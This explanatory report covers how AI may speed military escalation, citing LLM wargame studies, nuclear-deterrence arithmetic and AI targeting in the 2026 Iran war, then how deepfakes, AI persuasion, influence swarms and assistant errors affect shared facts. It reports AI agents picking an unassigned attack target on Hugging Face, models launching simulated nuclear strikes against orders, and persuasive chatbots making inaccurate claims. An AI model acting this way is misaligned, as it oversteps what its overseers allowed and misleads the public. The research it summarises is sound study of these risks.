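Time made a difference in October 1962, when many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy had almost a week to think before he made the crisis public, and he chose a naval blockade instead. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to decide when a warning system reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. His case is evidence that people can resist a machine's warning under pressure, but relying on every officer to do so would be unwise.

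AI could also create the emergency. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. The US or Chinese government might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The July attack on Hugging Face makes this scenario more plausible, because OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody had given them. A government hit by a similar attack could easily assume that somebody had ordered it.

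Whether a conflict grows depends on how strongly each side responds, as well as how fast. If each side answers with 1.2 times the force it has just received, seven exchanges multiply the violence by 3.6 and 24 exchanges multiply it by almost 80. Those 24 exchanges would take more than three weeks at one a day, but only a day at one an hour. If each side instead answers with 0.8 times the force, the violence shrinks, and faster exchanges only end the fighting sooner. AI's effect therefore depends greatly on whether it encourages stronger or weaker responses.

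### Advice that leans towards force

Language models are more likely to contribute to a war through staff work than by deciding when to fight, which no government has announced it will let them do. An officer might ask a model to summarise the intelligence and draft options. If the draft includes or favours forceful ones, a tired leader with little time might choose one of them. Researchers study this risk by putting models into wargames, which are simulated crises with rules and a fixed set of moves.

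Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large experiments, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight imaginary countries, and each country chose from 27 possible actions each day for 14 days. The actions ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored each from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

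All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26, but most of the other increases between the first and last days were too small to rule out chance. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. Training clearly affected the results, and all these models are now long out of date.

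The 2024 games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait, in which a new AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors. Three GPT models then simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

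GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the differences were towards violence and others away from it. The simulated teams chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon to select targets. More worryingly, describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so such a simulation would be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader might react.

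The concern remains with newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models. Some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer and richer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

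| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. These are meant for use on or near a battlefield, unlike strategic weapons, which threaten an enemy's homeland. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time when faced with nuclear threats or strikes. No model ever made a concession, even when losing.

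All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had built in random accidents that pushed some actions further up the scale than the player intended. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen such a dangerous step that a small accident was enough to cause all-out war.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended on whether the game had a deadline. It was so restrained in games without one that it lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons as defeat approached, and it won six of eight matches. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. Still, testing the model only in games without a deadline would have made it look almost too peaceful.

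The largest study used simpler questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined share of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

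The answers also changed between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and in 24% of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once could bring a president a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, when asking again would have produced a milder one.

### What wargames can and cannot show

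GPT-5.2 was tested in three of these experiments and behaved very differently in each. In the Jensen study, it almost never recommended nuclear use. In Payne's games, it was passive or highly aggressive depending on the deadline. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it launched a nuclear attack in at least 93% of runs in every condition.

The rules explain much of the nuclear use. In Touchent's game, the model advised a nuclear-armed country against one without nuclear weapons. The prompt asked the model to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians. Launching was always the winning move. Touchent framed the decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Payne's rules also rewarded force to some extent, since the side that escalated further gained territory. A high rate of nuclear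 use in such games therefore partly reflects how well a model plays them.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the rules. When Touchent translated the instructions into Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate in a game it was already winning fell from 40% to zero. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more after researchers primed them with the idea of coercion. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between models are too complicated for researchers to isolate the cause of a decision. It recommends changing a few details of a short scenario and running each version 100 times.

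This sensitivity can be used to reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the Rivera experiment with one small model with little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut it by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

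One model was easy to calm down with a prompt, but prompts can also make a model more aggressive. In the Jensen study, telling DeepSeek's model that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by about 8 percentage points. Officials in a real nuclear crisis would probably type something similar because it would be true. An armed force that wants cautious advice should therefore test its models with the kind of prompts that frightened, hurried people write, as well as carefully written ones.

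Payne suggests that fear may be part of what has kept human leaders from using nuclear weapons. People playing a wargame do not fully feel that fear, because nobody dies, so comparing them with models cannot settle whether AI would make real conflicts start sooner or grow faster. Wargames can still expose a model's habits, such as never conceding, that a buyer would want to know about before relying on it.

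The games also leave out the people who would receive the advice and could reject it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 US military cadets at West Point to identify aircraft within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong. They changed their first answer about 40% less often than 702 young members of the public, and were more likely to change it when the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

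That is encouraging, but the cadets had been much better at the task in practice (77% correct, against 52%), so they had more reason to trust themselves. They would not have that advantage over a system that combined hundreds of intelligence sources they could not read. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one, presumably because they stopped checking. As AI improves, its rare errors could therefore become more dangerous.

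### Fear for a country's nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate. A country has a strong reason not to strike first if its target could still destroy its cities afterwards. Countries protect their ability to retaliate by hiding some of their missiles on submarines or moving them around on trucks. AI could weaken this protection by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for the submarines and trucks faster than human analysts can, or by helping an attacker break into the networks that carry launch orders.

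A government that believed its weapons had become easy to find might keep them on higher alert, let more commanders launch them, or fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them. It might do so even if that belief were mistaken.

A disarming strike must be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and its enemy has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. Ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to 37%, but at least one would still probably survive. The defending country can also use AI to plan better hiding places and decoys.

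The defender's odds could be worse for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that each launcher fails independently, but one flaw in a shared command network could disable many at once, just as one flaw in shared login software could affect many banks. Second, missile defences that could not stop a full attack could still stop a small number of surviving missiles. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the United States is planning much larger missile defences, China is expanding its arsenal for reasons that remain uncertain, and France intends to enlarge its own. Governments have other motives for these decisions, so the decisions are not evidence that fear of AI has already led any country to build more weapons.

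There is little direct evidence about this mechanism. In Payne's scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In the Rivera experiment, GPT-3.5 justified one nuclear attack as a way to eliminate a neighbour's new nuclear weapons. These cases show that models can reproduce the reasoning, which is common in the Cold War literature they learned from, but not how a government would behave.

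### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A country may also attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Suppose a government thinks AI will give a rival an overwhelming military advantage within three years. The rival promises not to abuse that advantage, but nothing would force it to keep its word. The government may then prefer to go to war now, or sabotage the rival's data centres, rather than have to give in later. The danger is greatest when the government thinks the lead will be permanent and that little time is left to prevent it.

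Similar fears have contributed to wars before. In 1914 some German generals were willing to risk war partly because they expected that within a few years Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to defeat. But governments have often held back. The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union in the late 1940s to preserve its monopoly on nuclear weapons, but did not, and in the 1960s it considered and rejected an attack on China's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel did attack Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China, the countries closest to leading in AI, both have them.

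An AI lead is also harder to measure than a lead in missiles or divisions, which could make a government panic too early or leave it too unsure to act. In cyber ability, at least, leads have so far been short, with downloadable models about half a year behind the best ones. Competitors have little reason to go to war over a lead they can erase in months. They would have more reason if the leader could use its AI to improve the next generation so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

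Payne reports that the models' reasoning referred to closing windows of opportunity in every game between a rising and a declining power. However, in at least some of these games, the instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude's reasoning mentioned it. The result is better evidence that models follow prompts than that AI will produce preventive wars.

### What AI has done in current wars

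The clearest evidence of faster warfare comes from Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's Claude provided part of its reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

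Maven had already reduced the number of people needed for such work. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people using it performed about as well as a targeting operation with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to check 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each. Far more people may have checked targets in Iran, but a commander who uses AI to save staff as well as time will reduce the attention each target gets.

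On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings, so AI's role remains unconfirmed. People can make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their computer's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing 290 people.

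Other armed forces use similar tools. Israel has used AI to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses it to combine battlefield data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when AI targeting began, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it, though the timing does not prove that AI caused the rise. Access is also spreading beyond the armed forces that commission such systems. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, which means that both sides of the war were interested in the company's model.

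It is well documented that AI let American commanders strike more targets sooner, and O'Connor lists Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among those killed with Maven's help on the first day. Killing a head of state is a major escalation. But people chose to attack him, and these accounts don't show that they would have spared him without AI, or that the war would not have happened without it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If that belief made an attack seem easy, AI may have helped to start the war by making leaders overconfident, which the wargames do not test. Showing this would take evidence of what American and Israeli leaders expected before they ordered the attack.

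Faster targeting did not produce a short war. By July, Cooper reportedly thought American forces had mostly run out of listed targets, yet Iran was still striking American forces in late November. AI sped up finding and hitting targets but did little to settle what either government would accept as an end to the war.

### Reasons to expect caution

People who doubt that AI will cause wars point out that leaders still decide whether to fight and have strong personal and political reasons to avoid a nuclear exchange. In May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan. The fighting between the two nuclear powers escalated quickly but stopped within days, without the use of nuclear weapons. The wargames reproduce little of this pressure on leaders, because a model loses nothing by starting a simulated nuclear war.

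Better intelligence can also prevent wars that begin with a misjudgement. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had very few. AI that analysed such images quickly and accurately could calm a crisis by confirming that a rival's forces had not moved. It could also help expose forged evidence before a government acted on it. These benefits depend on whether leaders trust the analysis and whether the AI is right, particularly in unusual situations for which it has few past examples.

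Fast weapons technology has not so far led to nuclear war, though many people during the Cold War expected long-range missiles and computerised warning systems to make it nearly automatic. The warning systems did produce false alarms, but people caught them. This is evidence that people can still exercise judgement when technology is fast, but the record covers only about 80 years and a handful of serious crises. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been about 45%.

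These arguments are strongest against the idea that AI will push a cautious government into a war it does not want. They are weaker against the worry that AI will shorten warning times, because even a cautious leader needs time to decide. They also apply less to conflicts below the nuclear level, where the Iran war has shown that governments are willing to use AI at scale.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

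In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes this principle as the basis for more recent proposals. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some version of the commitment.

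The commitment addresses the most frightening possibility, a machine that launches by itself. It does not stop a government from using AI to detect an attack, judge who was responsible or draft possible responses. A president with four minutes to approve a model's recommendation would still comply. Most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war would therefore remain possible even if every country kept its promise.

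Cooperation since then has been uneven. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that year's review conference of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended without an agreed final document. Perry World House still thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than others in either field, because worry about AI has created new interest in cooperation. AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Shortly before the visit, the American and Chinese experts who had described the minutes-long crisis urged both governments to prepare for such a crisis.

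Governments can more easily accept a rule about who makes the final decision than limits on the software behind it. Inspectors could count missiles under the old treaties, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Measures that slow a crisis down avoid part of this problem. For example, one government could use a direct line to quickly tell another that its AI has malfunctioned. Neither side would need to inspect the other's code, although the government receiving the call would still have to decide whether to believe it.

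## Is AI weakening the facts that a society shares?

AI has also changed some of the evidence that people within a country use to decide which reports to believe. It has made forgeries cheap to produce, and chatbots can shift people's political opinions in about nine minutes. Researchers have measured that persuasion carefully in experiments but have found little sign that fakes or chatbots have decided an election. They know less about whether AI is making people doubt sources that deserve trust.

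### Three harms to measure separately

Shared facts are the factual claims that people who disagree politically still accept, and the sources they trust to settle them. AI could weaken these shared facts by making people believe something false, lowering their trust in sources that are usually right, or leaving them unable to agree on what would settle a question. Each harm can occur without the others. For example, a voter who believes a fake video of a candidate may still accept a newspaper's correction, while another who believes nothing false about an election may refuse to accept any court's ruling on it.

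Researchers measure false belief by showing a claim to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Trust is harder to measure because losing trust in an unreliable website is an improvement. Researchers can measure the gap between a person's trust in reliable sources and in unreliable ones, but this gap can stay the same even when trust in reliable sources falls. If someone's trust falls from 70 to 50 out of 100 for good newspapers and from 40 to 20 for bad ones, the gap stays at 30, although the person now learns less from the good newspapers.

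A pollster could measure agreement on evidence by asking both sides before a vote which recounts and rulings they would accept, then asking again after the result. After the 2020 American presidential election, courts rejected more than 60 lawsuits that challenged the outcome, yet polls kept finding that most Republicans doubted Joe Biden's victory. Those doubts were widespread well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a country can lose agreement on facts even without AI.

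Surveys of trust in news are another reason not to blame AI for too much. The share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that they had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media had already fallen from about 70% in the 1970s to 40% in 2020, before reaching 28% in 2025. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that average trust in news across several dozen countries stayed at about 40% for the three years to 2025, while chatbots and image generators were spreading quickly. If AI were already destroying trust everywhere, that average should have fallen.

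### Forged images and voices

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. It is most useful to a forger when the audience has little time to check it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an automated telephone call in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Biden still won the primary easily, and regulators later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

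*CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made political videos, cites deepfakes from Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. One imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster and showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denied it immediately and won with 63% of the vote.

Both fakes were easy to disprove because they contained public claims that the victim could deny within hours. A fake private conversation is harder to disprove. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a recording circulated in which a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The law restricted campaign coverage just before the vote, which made a public rebuttal harder. Šimečka's party lost, and many commentators blamed the recording, but no one has shown that it changed the result.

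### Dismissing genuine evidence

Fakes can also help people who never make one, because a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Politicians have tried something similar with evidence that was merely inconvenient. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, although thousands of people attended the rally and many filmed it.

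Suppose a voter cannot tell real recordings of politicians from forged ones. If 1% of such recordings are fake, the voter can be 99% sure that a new one is genuine. If 30% are fake, the voter can be only 70% sure. A genuine recording of a bribe is then weaker evidence, even though the voter has made no mistake and believes nothing false.

A good test could repair most of the damage. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine recordings. The chance that a recording that passes is genuine would then be

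(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

This works only if both sides trust the detector. The tools most people have available are also poor at detecting AI-generated content. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American research and advocacy group, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the fake themselves.

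Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Calling a written report fake won back more support than apologising or keeping quiet. This mostly failed when there was video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media. The surveys predate cheap, realistic AI video, so the finding about video is the most likely to be out of date.

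Doubt can also spread when no politician is lying. In a 2020 study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, 2,005 British people watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left them uncertain more often than it deceived them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change a candidate's popularity. Some of this distrust may be sensible, because social media carries many fakes. It becomes harmful when people extend it to sources that check what they publish.

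### Does the supply of fakes matter?

The sceptical case comes mainly from Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, producing more false stories would have little effect. Anyone who wants to read that an election was stolen can already find more such stories than they have time for, most other people see very little misinformation, and any new story must still compete for attention. They argued that higher-quality fakes would also add little, because a real photograph with a false caption already convinces the people who want to believe it.

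A review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports part of this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, such as when campaigns used AI to translate a speech. They judged that people could have made the deceptive content without AI at modest cost, for instance by hiring an impersonator. They took their cases from a list compiled by journalists, so the review is a better guide to what the public noticed than to everything that circulated.

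The argument about demand fits the arithmetic of how stories spread. If each person who believes a false story convinces 0.5 others on average, the story dies out. A forger who uses AI to write ten times as many stories may gain more initial believers, but each believer still convinces only 0.5 others on average. To make a story keep spreading, the forger must make people more likely to share it or to believe it when they see it, for example by making it look popular.

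### Networks that simulate agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of networks of AI agents that pose as ordinary people. Older influence campaigns were fairly easy to spot because they relied on paid workers or simple programs that repeated the same text. AI agents can give each account its own personality and history, reply to real users and change their message when the first one fails, and one operator could run thousands of these accounts.

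People often judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to agree. If 300 of the 1,000 real users in a discussion support a claim, and an operator adds 500 fake accounts that also support it, the apparent support rises from 30% to 53% and a minority view looks like the majority's. The fake accounts do not need to persuade anyone with an argument. They could also weaken the sceptics' strongest argument, because they spread claims as well as produce them.

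Schroeder and colleagues describe a threat but do not measure its effect on public opinion, and they write that its ultimate impact is "not predetermined". Evidence from actual operations is still limited. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, according to Ahmed. The operatives tried to place the stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. This shows that AI-written propaganda can get past editors, but it does not show that many people read or believed it.

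Platforms can remove accounts that behave alike, but AI agents can vary their behaviour. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed internal documents, also says that someone can keep changing a post slightly until a version gets past the moderation rules. OpenAI caught the Iranian group on its own service, but only the platforms could spot a group that ran a downloaded model.

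### How persuasive are chatbots?

The best-measured danger is persuasion in conversation, a form of the "harmful manipulation" that providers must assess under the EU's Code of Practice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

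The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

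Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that chatbots will persuade by exploiting personal data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. Interactive messages had no clear advantage either, which conflicts with the result for GPT-4o. The British experiments were far larger and could detect a difference of three points that a smaller study might miss.

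Making many factual claims worked best. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as they could. But their claims also became less accurate. Checkers rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than six on average, and 30% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical set-up.

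When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). An honest campaigner can therefore use the same method, but a model trained purely to persuade may mislead people as a side effect.

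Such a model can be inexpensive. The researchers had a small downloadable model generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn, then used the one most likely to persuade. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o achieved. The best models have also improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions and 11 continental champions.

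### Conversations about real candidates

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than votes. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles during national election campaigns (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how many more participants said they would vote for a candidate after talking to a chatbot that argued for that candidate than after talking to one that argued for the rival.

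| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Difference in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The effects were probably smaller in the United States because most voters already had firm opinions about both candidates. When the researchers told the chatbot arguing for Poilievre to avoid facts and evidence, it lost most of its effect on votes. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

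The figures in the table combine some participants' movement towards one candidate with other participants' movement towards the rival. Support for Harris rose by only 2.1 points among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for her, and support for Trump rose by only 1.4 points among those who talked to the one that argued for him. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also reports that about a third of the effect on opinions lasted more than a month.

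### From a laboratory to an electorate

To estimate what such conversations would do to a whole election, multiply the share of voters who have one by the size of the effect and by the fraction that survives until voting day. If 5% of American voters talked to Harris's chatbot a month before the election, her share of the vote would rise by

0.05 × 2.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.035 percentage points

or about 35 votes in every 100,000. Suppose instead that a fifth of Canadian voters talked to Poilievre's chatbot on the eve of the election. Support for him rose by 7.2 points after such a conversation in the experiment, so he would gain about 1.4 points, enough to decide a close race. But Carney's campaign would have every reason to do the same. If it reached as many people, he would gain about 1 point and the net change would be only 0.4.

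Reaching a fifth of the voters would also be difficult. Researchers paid the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political argument with a machine. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to real campaigns. The direction of any bias is hard to tell, because a warning may make people more resistant, while payment makes them more attentive.

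A slant in an assistant that people already use is less likely to be offset by competition or to fade with time, because no rival chatbot would automatically cancel it and people might consult the assistant again every week. However, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. It also describes research in which users asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, much more often than for a view on whom to support.

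Other surveys suggest that AI reaches more people, because many encounter it without seeking it out. Xinhua cites a survey by a foundation for American political consultants, which found that about two in five voters had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Political groups on the left and the right now study how AI models describe candidates and which sources the models use, and one group offers ways to change the descriptions. A successful change would reach everyone who asked about the candidate, whatever their politics.

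### Errors in answers about the news

An AI assistant can mislead people without anyone intending it. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants questions about the news in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. The most common were problems with sources, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it, which affected 31% of answers. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. About 20% of all answers had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, so the often-quoted 45% does not mean that nearly half the answers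 were false.

False attribution is a particular threat to shared facts because a reader who discovers the error may blame the broadcaster and lose trust in a source that was right. BBC research published alongside the study found that just over a third of British adults trusted AI to summarise news accurately.

The participating broadcasters had an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers. The study also didn't compare the assistants with other sources people might rely on, such as a headline or a friend's account. The figures come from the middle of 2025, so they describe models that are now well out of date. The assistants were already improving. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in the second, according to ASIS.

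AI answers about how to vote have since become more accurate. In an audit that Bode and Groome describe, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots and AI search summaries were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. At that rate, they would still give about 50,000 to 80,000 wrong answers for every million questions.

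Such errors can be correlated. A hundred local newspapers will seldom all make the same mistake about a polling day, but one popular assistant can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. The developer can also correct it for everyone at once, if somebody reports it in time.

### What happened in real elections

"First AI election" turned out to be a poor description of 2024, though according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many experts had expected it to fit. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers may miss convincing fakes, but Kapoor and Narayanan's review also found little sign of a new kind of problem.

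American campaigns spent far more on AI advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections than in 2024. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 advertisements made or altered with AI by early September. Six weeks later, the project had found 220, on which $137 million had been spent. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the final figure was more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. By comparison, Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts total spending on Senate advertisements at $463 million in two weeks.

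Many of these advertisements were not subtle. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

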